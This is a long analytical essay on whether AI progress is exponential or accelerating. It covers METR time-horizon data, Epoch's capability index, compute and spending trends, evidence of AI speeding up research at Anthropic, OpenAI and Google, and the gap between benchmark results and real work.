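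Small differences in how quickly the doubling time shrinks can change the forecast by years. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, that happens after 80 months. If the doubling time doesn't shrink, it never happens. Yet after three doublings the 10% path is only 17 days ahead of the 5% path. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly four doublings wide, so measurements this noisy can't distinguish between the two paths. According to the METR note, changing the one number that controls this shrinking in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

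The argument also depends on how the horizon is defined. If skilled people succeed less than half the time on tasks above some length, an equally good AI system would have a finite 50% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares AI success rates with those of people who tried the same tasks, and estimates that AI could match them at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR gives those human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The same post concludes that METR's own measure so far gives little support to superexponential growth.

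METR tested one superexponential curve, a hyperbola, on models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted the models' time horizons much better than the hyperbola did, and much better than a straight line. This rules out a strong upward bend in those years but not a slight one, and it doesn't cover the faster growth since then.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* examines how much the results on METR's second suite can show about the shape of the curve. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, while the reanalysis estimates everything at once with item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students fairly when some questions are harder than others. Each AI model gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty that depends on its length but can be higher or lower than usual for that length.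 The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range using the data.

The reanalysis then fits four paths for ability over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in hours, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic path is superexponential. The power law could have been slower or faster than exponential, and the fitted curve is faster. The saturating path is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four predict results left out of the fit about equally well, and their probabilities are about equally well calibrated, but their forecasts are years apart. The table gives the average forecast for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and when it will reach 125 years, which one forecast of automated coding uses as a threshold.

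| Path of ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

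Even the arrival of a month-long horizon might not settle the question. If it came in summer 2028, that date would fall inside all three intervals. For a fifth path, on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, the data barely changed the analyst's initial assumption about that date.

A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the older results, which go back to GPT-2, and guessed that only the linear path and a slightly superlinear power law would fit well over the full period. The analyst reran it on both suites combined and still found little difference between the four paths. But none of these smooth paths fit the bend in 2024 well, and the reanalysis did not test a path with a sudden break, the shape that gave Epoch's best forecasts. Its intervals are also too narrow, because it treats the human times as exact.

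The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR staff replied that their fitted curves already reflect most of that variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. If the claim is right, the forecast dates at 80% are 10 to 20 months later, but it doesn't help distinguish the four shapes.

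### When a straight line and an exponential describe the same progress

The ECI rises in a straight line on Epoch's chart, while the number of hours rises exponentially on METR's. The two trends are consistent because an ability score has no natural scale.

To build the ECI, Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

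C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope. With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below should score 27%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results at once. It can therefore compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Each model needs at least four results. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

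METR's formula is equivalent to Epoch's. If C is the logarithm of a model's horizon h, and D is the logarithm of a task's length t, then e^(C − D) is h/t, and Epoch's formula becomes 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a), which is METR's curve for an agent's chance of success. In effect, Epoch reports C and METR reports e^C. The same test results can therefore produce linear growth in C and exponential growth in e^C.

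Suppose a test has ten tasks that take a person one minute, ten that take two minutes, ten that take four, and so on. If each year's model passes the next ten tasks in order of length, the number of tasks passed grows linearly, while the length of the longest task passed doubles every year.

Real models show this pattern too. The table gives both measures for six of them.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon |
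|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 147 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 12 hours |

Between the first row and the last, the ECI rises by just under 4 points for each doubling of the horizon. Epoch estimated roughly 5 points per doubling when it launched the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three to four months, close to what METR measures directly. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is larger than all the progress before it when measured in hours, but about a sixth of the gain since GPT-4 when measured in ECI points.

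General ability scores track METR's time horizons closely enough to predict them. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared the two for 19 models and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a month before METR added the model to its chart. The result looked like a leap when it came out, but Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model wasn't far off the existing trend on the ECI.

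Neither the ECI nor task length in hours is the true scale of ability. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing comes from assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. Stretching the ability scale by any increasing function and adjusting the curve to match gives exactly the same predicted scores. Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Hours are a real unit, but they measure task length and don't show how much more ability a two-hour task needs than a one-hour task.

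Some conclusions therefore depend on the choice of scale. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues has an inflection point in June 2025 when plotted in hours, but none when plotted in the logarithm of hours, where it bends downwards from the start. Gentle acceleration also depends on the scale, because rescaling the axis can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line, or a straight line into an upward curve.

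A sudden change of slope remains when the scale is smoothly stretched. Stretching the scale multiplies the speed of progress by a factor that depends on the level of ability. If the stretch is smooth, that factor is the same just before and just after the break, so a trend that suddenly becomes twice as steep on the original scale also becomes twice as steep on the stretched one. Epoch's finding of a break in 2024 is therefore better evidence about AI than the straightness of its lines. The exception is a scale that itself changes at the break. Both the ECI and METR's suite join easier tests to harder ones, and the best models were moving from the easier tests to the harder ones at about the time reasoning models arrived. If the harder tests separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, part of the break could come from the tests.

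A plateau would also show up on any scale, since stretching a flat line leaves it flat. The ECI record has sometimes stalled for months. It rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, then by 12 points in the next ten months or less. The nine weeks without a new record in summer 2026 were shorter than that lull, so they are weak evidence of a ceiling.

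## What drives the growth, and could it slow down or feed on itself?

A fairly simple explanation for the steady pace of AI progress is that developers have put exponentially more chips, money, data and researchers into AI, and exponential inputs tend to produce steady gains in test results. If this is right, progress should slow when growth in those inputs slows. The main reason to expect otherwise is that AI systems now do some of the research.

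### Why exponential inputs produce steady gains

Compute, short for computing power, is the easiest input to count. Test results generally improve by about the same amount each time developers multiply training compute by the same factor. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second step takes ten times as many extra units. If C is a capability score such as the ECI and X is compute:

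C = a + b·ln X

The constant b sets how much each multiplication is worth. If compute starts at X₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, the score becomes:

C = a + b·ln X₀ + bg·t

This is a straight line in time with slope bg, although the same progress is exponential when measured in hours of task length. The rule is approximate, and b differs between kinds of test.

The slope depends on how fast compute is growing, not on how much there is. If compute grows sixfold a year, g is about 1.8, and if it grows 2.5-fold a year, g is about 0.9. Slowing from the first rate to the second would leave the line straight but make it about half as steep.

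Better algorithms can make up the difference by raising effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of expert forecasts, defined "three times as fast" AI progress in terms of effective compute. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, progress at three times that pace fits three years of growth into one, a thousandfold increase rather than a thirtyfold one.

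### How separate S-curves add up to a trend

Every training method eventually stops delivering gains, but the overall trend can stay straight if a new method's gains grow as the old one's shrink. Suppose each method adds 10 points to a capability score along an S-curve with an initial growth rate of 2 per year, and a new method reaches its inflection point every two years. A method adds 5 points a year at its inflection point, but about a third of a point a year two years later. Together, the overlapping curves always rise by between 4.3 and 5.7 points a year, which would look like a straight line in noisy data. If no new method followed the latest one, growth would drop to about 2 points a year one year after the latest method's inflection point, and to less than half a point a year after two.

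Chatbots' first big gains came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers later added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This produced reasoning models, and Epoch AI dates the break in its capability trend to their arrival.

The first method may since have become productive again. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi attributes much of Claude Mythos Preview's jump to its size, because Anthropic had worked out how to train a much larger model usefully. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the jump was equal to at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and leaves open whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

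Gains from reinforcement learning should slow as it takes up more of the training compute. It began with a tiny share, so developers could expand it much faster than total compute. Suppose total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Its compute then grows 450-fold, or about 21-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute can soon grow only as fast as the total, threefold a year. Under the logarithmic rule, its yearly contribution to the score would fall by nearly two-thirds.

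According to this argument, the fast growth since 2024 is a one-off gain, and growth will then return to its earlier rate. That would fit the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts, but Anthropic's results up to October 2026 don't show one. The argument could still be right, because larger models or help from AI could have made up for weaker gains from reinforcement learning.

### Chips and money in 2026

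The total supply of compute is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than it did just after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. These chips also run models for users, so the total doesn't show how much compute goes into training.

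The largest AI data centres have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can therefore keep enlarging their biggest training runs for a while by concentrating their chips at single sites, even if total supply grows more slowly.

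Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. In an earlier count of leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that their performance doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and cost about 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved by only about a third a year. If companies held their budgets flat, the compute they could buy would grow only at that rate. Under the logarithmic rule, compute's contribution to progress would fall by more than two-thirds.

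Budgets are still growing. In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its 2026 spending forecast from $190 billion to about $205 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). But such spending is becoming harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building. Rising revenue helps pay for more compute (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*), so the limit on spending depends partly on how fast sales grow.

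Money can't immediately remove every limit on growth, either. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of parts such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could scale. He also blamed commercial pressure for a decline in openly shared research, and ideas now spread more slowly between laboratories.

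### When AI helps to build AI

If AI systems do part of the research, the product of the process becomes one of its inputs. The growth equation from the first section describes this loop, with A for the level of AI technology:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The factor k stands for what people supply from outside, such as chips and staff. The exponent p combines two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, which raises p, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, which lowers p.

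Suppose A starts at 1, and k is set so that A doubles every year when p is 1. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling of A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Second | 20 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Third | 29 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fourth | 41 months | 12 months | 4 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is below 1, doublings take longer and longer, so growth is slower than exponential even though AI is helping to build AI. At p = 1.5, the formula gives an infinite value after 35 months, but chips, electricity or time for experiments would run out first.

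So AI can contribute a great deal to its own development without setting off an explosion. A speed-up also doesn't prove that p is above 1. The growth rate of A is k·A^(p−1), which can rise because of feedback or because a company raises k by buying more chips and hiring more people. On an index that behaves roughly like the logarithm of A, such as the ECI, this growth rate is the slope of the line, so a doubling of the slope could come from either or both.

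Research also has steps that AI can't easily shorten. If coding takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, making the coding 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same caution to company surveys. On its reading of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, research labour would have to speed up about eightfold for overall progress to double.

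Code output is an equally indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

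METR has also tested whether agents can improve AI training on their own. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six AI models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which cut the time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%. By METR's very rough estimate, each 1% takes $2,500 of human labour, so $10,000 would have paid for a cut of about 4%. Agents working alone were therefore a poor substitute for skilled people on this task in mid-2026. The test doesn't measure how much the same agents help a researcher who directs them, and more capable models have come out since.

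### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on feedback comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would stop it. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

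Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to Zvi, who quotes the report at length.

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also includes benchmarks outsiders can't see. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate of 1.7, from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, did not include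 the newest results.

Overall, METR estimates that the speed-up on well-specified tasks is about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. This wider range reflects judgment as well as statistics, and METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. They had reason to be cautious, as METR explains in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. A marked speed-up would normally be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

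METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year.

The timing gives this some support. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the line steepens in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Anthropic reports that in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

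But AI probably didn't start the speed-up. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an earlier, weaker generation of models. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The case for feedback therefore depends mostly on 2026, a short period with few models.

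In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors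 how to go faster.

The public scores allow a lower estimate. Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after accounting for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on the redacted evidence. If he is right, outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR reran the public analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly always got a figure close to two. But these checks don't answer Ord's objection if the larger training run also raised the scores of all the later models.

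Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. The reasons METR gives for why its figure could be too high include Anthropic's unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 and the AECI's reliance on tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that the figure could be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

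METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because new information changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. Anthropic said in a November stock-market filing that it had crossed its own threshold for two years' progress in one year, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

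### Google's results and the role of spending

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", even though AI was automating some components of research while humans remained involved. Both findings can be true if the steps that still need people or compute set the overall pace, as in the project where 12-fold faster coding saved less than half the time.

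A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, telling the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors, had sped up Google's model development. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports the interview. Google had released several newer models by then, so conditions could have changed since the October assessment. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of the speed-up in the published accounts, and his company competes closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. The October finding is the stronger evidence on Google, and it suggests that heavy use of AI in research doesn't automatically double the pace.

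The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation for the recent acceleration. According to Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and that how much came from AI remains open. In the equation, Imas and Garicano put more weight on k, while METR puts more on feedback.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a research budget also pays for experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. Spending on agents can count as rising inputs in an economist's analysis and as help from AI in METR's. The difference matters most when budget growth slows, because a speed-up that Anthropic bought with extra spending would then fade, while one that came from better AI could continue if each new model speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of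 the next improvement.

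## Does growth on tests carry over to real work?

AI systems do much worse at the work companies give them than their test results suggest. This gap doesn't by itself end exponential growth, because performance on real work can be lower and still improve at the same rate. A slower rate of improvement would matter more. The few months of company data suggest that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests, most clearly where the work needs a high success rate, but the data are too imprecise to establish this.

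### Why tests could overstate progress

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, because the model learns from the score. Benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task, since grading thousands of attempts by hand would be slow and expensive. AI companies can therefore train models most easily on the kinds of work that tests measure best.

Suppose a company trains a model to do bookkeeping. A program can check whether the model matched 500 invoices to the right payments, but it can't easily check whether the model was right to query an odd invoice with the supplier. With training, the number of invoices the model matches correctly could double every few months while its judgment about the odd ones hardly changes. The company's chart would accurately show exponential growth in matching, but it wouldn't measure that judgment.

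So the objection applies even if the measurements are correct. It also applies to the 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI found on measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Lee writes that such tests leave out how workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people, how goals change partway through, and how colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

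In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases much of his argument on METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, and none involves other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the AI changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors based on such differences. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

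That figure is strong evidence of how capable AI was in early 2025, but weaker evidence of the trend. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the cleaner half. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison is only partial evidence that the trend carries over to real work.

Witkin also objects to how METR measured the time people take on tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task in the set that supplied most of its longer tasks. It paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed and success. If people worked slowly, every time horizon is too long, but the doubling time changes little unless the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent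 error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR measured.

His remaining complaint is that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in the same set have public solutions. But memorized answers probably explain little of the long-run trend, because most models' horizons barely changed when METR left out the public tasks.

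Marcus is more concerned with what people infer from the chart. A 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs dependable work, and the chart covers only software tasks that take a day or two at most, while engineers may oversee projects for months or years. He expects the methods behind recent gains to work best in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, and sees no reason to assume they will work as well elsewhere.

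METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. It called the link between rising capability and real-world impact unclear.

### What AI does inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published the most detailed figures on real work in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). It used an AI agent to classify the tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. The company grouped these tasks by the estimated time a person would need and tracked success from January to July. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

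Success rates generally rose for tasks of all lengths. However, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The sample comes from real work, but it leaves out uncertain outcomes and so favours tasks whose results are easy to judge.

OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

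Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also cites OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

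Agents can be valuable at these success rates if someone checks their work. In one of OpenAI's polls, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction matters, since a month later agents working alone still failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

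Google's evidence is more limited. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of research and drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff handed over only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

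CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT* relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees complained Argon did worse at real coding than its test scores implied, especially in designing user interfaces. It also reports that Kavukcuoglu disagreed and that Google had given Argon the task of rewriting the foundations of Fuchsia, an operating system with 800,000 lines of code. Neither the complaints nor the Fuchsia project includes a success rate.

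### Work that calls for judgment

Company records mix easy and hard requests, so they can't show how well AI does the work that is hardest to check. METR tested some of that work directly in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

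Models did improve at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. These labels don't give a growth rate, because nobody knows how much improvement lies between them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's researchers describe similar weaknesses. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports that some of them complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review. These are the researchers' opinions of how AI compares with them, not measurements. One researcher who felt better than AI at picking ideas doubted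 that this would last long.

The researchers also distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out. Those who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on the early stage of training developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

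### How long a gap would delay the trend

Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, in real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. He calculates the benchmark estimates by converting ECI scores into METR's 80% horizons, using the rule that the horizon doubles with about every five ECI points.

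Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Without this adjustment, the gap would be even wider. The adjustment makes sense in principle, because a skilled person would fail an impossible task too. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes in September, but that wouldn't remove impossible tasks, because it can be clear that an agent failed one.

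OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table applies METR's formula, which relates success to task length, to the November figures. It uses the geometric midpoints of the two groups of tasks, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, as their task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
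| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation gives 16 minutes for October, which matches Naam's estimate without using his adjustment. If 10% of the requests were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes, and the gap would be 20-fold instead of 33-fold. These are extrapolations from tasks of at least two hours, so they support Naam's order of magnitude but not his exact number.

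The benchmark estimates are also extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's gap would be 15-fold measured against that horizon, although newer models would probably score higher.

Part of the gap may also come from differences in how well the people being timed know the project. METR measures how long a skilled newcomer takes, and on some of METR's own repair tasks newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a difference that large would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam recognizes the difference but argues that it is too small to explain the whole gap.

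Even if the full 33-fold gap is real, its effect on the trend is limited. Let G be the gap and T the doubling time. If G stays constant, real work reaches any given task length later than tests do by:

delay = T·log₂ G

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32), which is an 18-month delay at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A 100-fold gap, about what Naam finds for the original AI 2027 forecast, would take two years to close. Test results and real work would both grow exponentially, following parallel lines on a logarithmic axis.

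An 18-month delay still matters to an employer deciding whom to hire next year. It also means that forecasts based directly on test results will predict progress in real work at least 18 months too early. But the delay gives no reason to expect growth to stop, and people who dismiss AI because it performs poorly at work today could find that its work matches today's test results in a year and a half.

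### Why slower growth would matter more

If AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the delay keeps getting longer. Suppose the 80% horizon is nine hours on tests and 16 minutes in real work, and the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The test horizon would then reach a working month (167 hours) in about 15 months. The table shows when the real-work horizon would reach a working month at three doubling times.

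| Doubling time in real work | Time to reach a working month | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 years 9 months | 33-fold |
| 7.2 months | 5 years 7 months | about 330-fold |
| 18 months | 13 years 11 months | about 1,300-fold |

Growth in real work is exponential in all three rows, but the test trend is a useful guide to it only in the first. In the other two, tests would become less informative over time. Real work could also follow an S-curve and level off before reaching a working month, even as test results kept doubling.

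Naam concludes from the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October that the gap is widening. The calculation from OpenAI's published rates also suggests this. From March to October, the 80% horizon rose by only about 30%, which would mean a doubling time of more than a year and a half, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Over a period about twice as long, since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months under Naam's rule.

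The two horizons diverge because agents improved more, relative to where they started, on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. One possible reason is that many of the remaining failures have little to do with length. An agent that doesn't understand the system it is working on, or is given an ambiguous request, may fail at a 20-minute task as readily as at a four-hour one. If so, Marcus's concern about reliability also applies to growth, since AI could handle ever longer tasks without becoming dependable enough to work alone.

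But the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If October's rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 34 minutes, not 16. If they had been 44% and 37%, it would be under four minutes. Changes of two percentage points can therefore turn rapid growth into a steep decline. The same changes move the doubling time of the 50% horizon only between 4.3 and 7.6 months. Growth at the short end of that range is about as fast as METR has measured on tests since 2023, and growth at the long end is roughly half as fast.

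Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the trend in either direction. Success rates will rise more slowly than ability if researchers give agents harder work as models improve, and faster if they learn which requests agents handle well. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the September figures can't simply extend the series backwards. Google's data cover a single period, so they can show a gap but not a trend.

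METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun shows improvement between generations of models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made small gains. However, these results can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because the earlier models started from effectively zero. The contest is also easier to score than most research.

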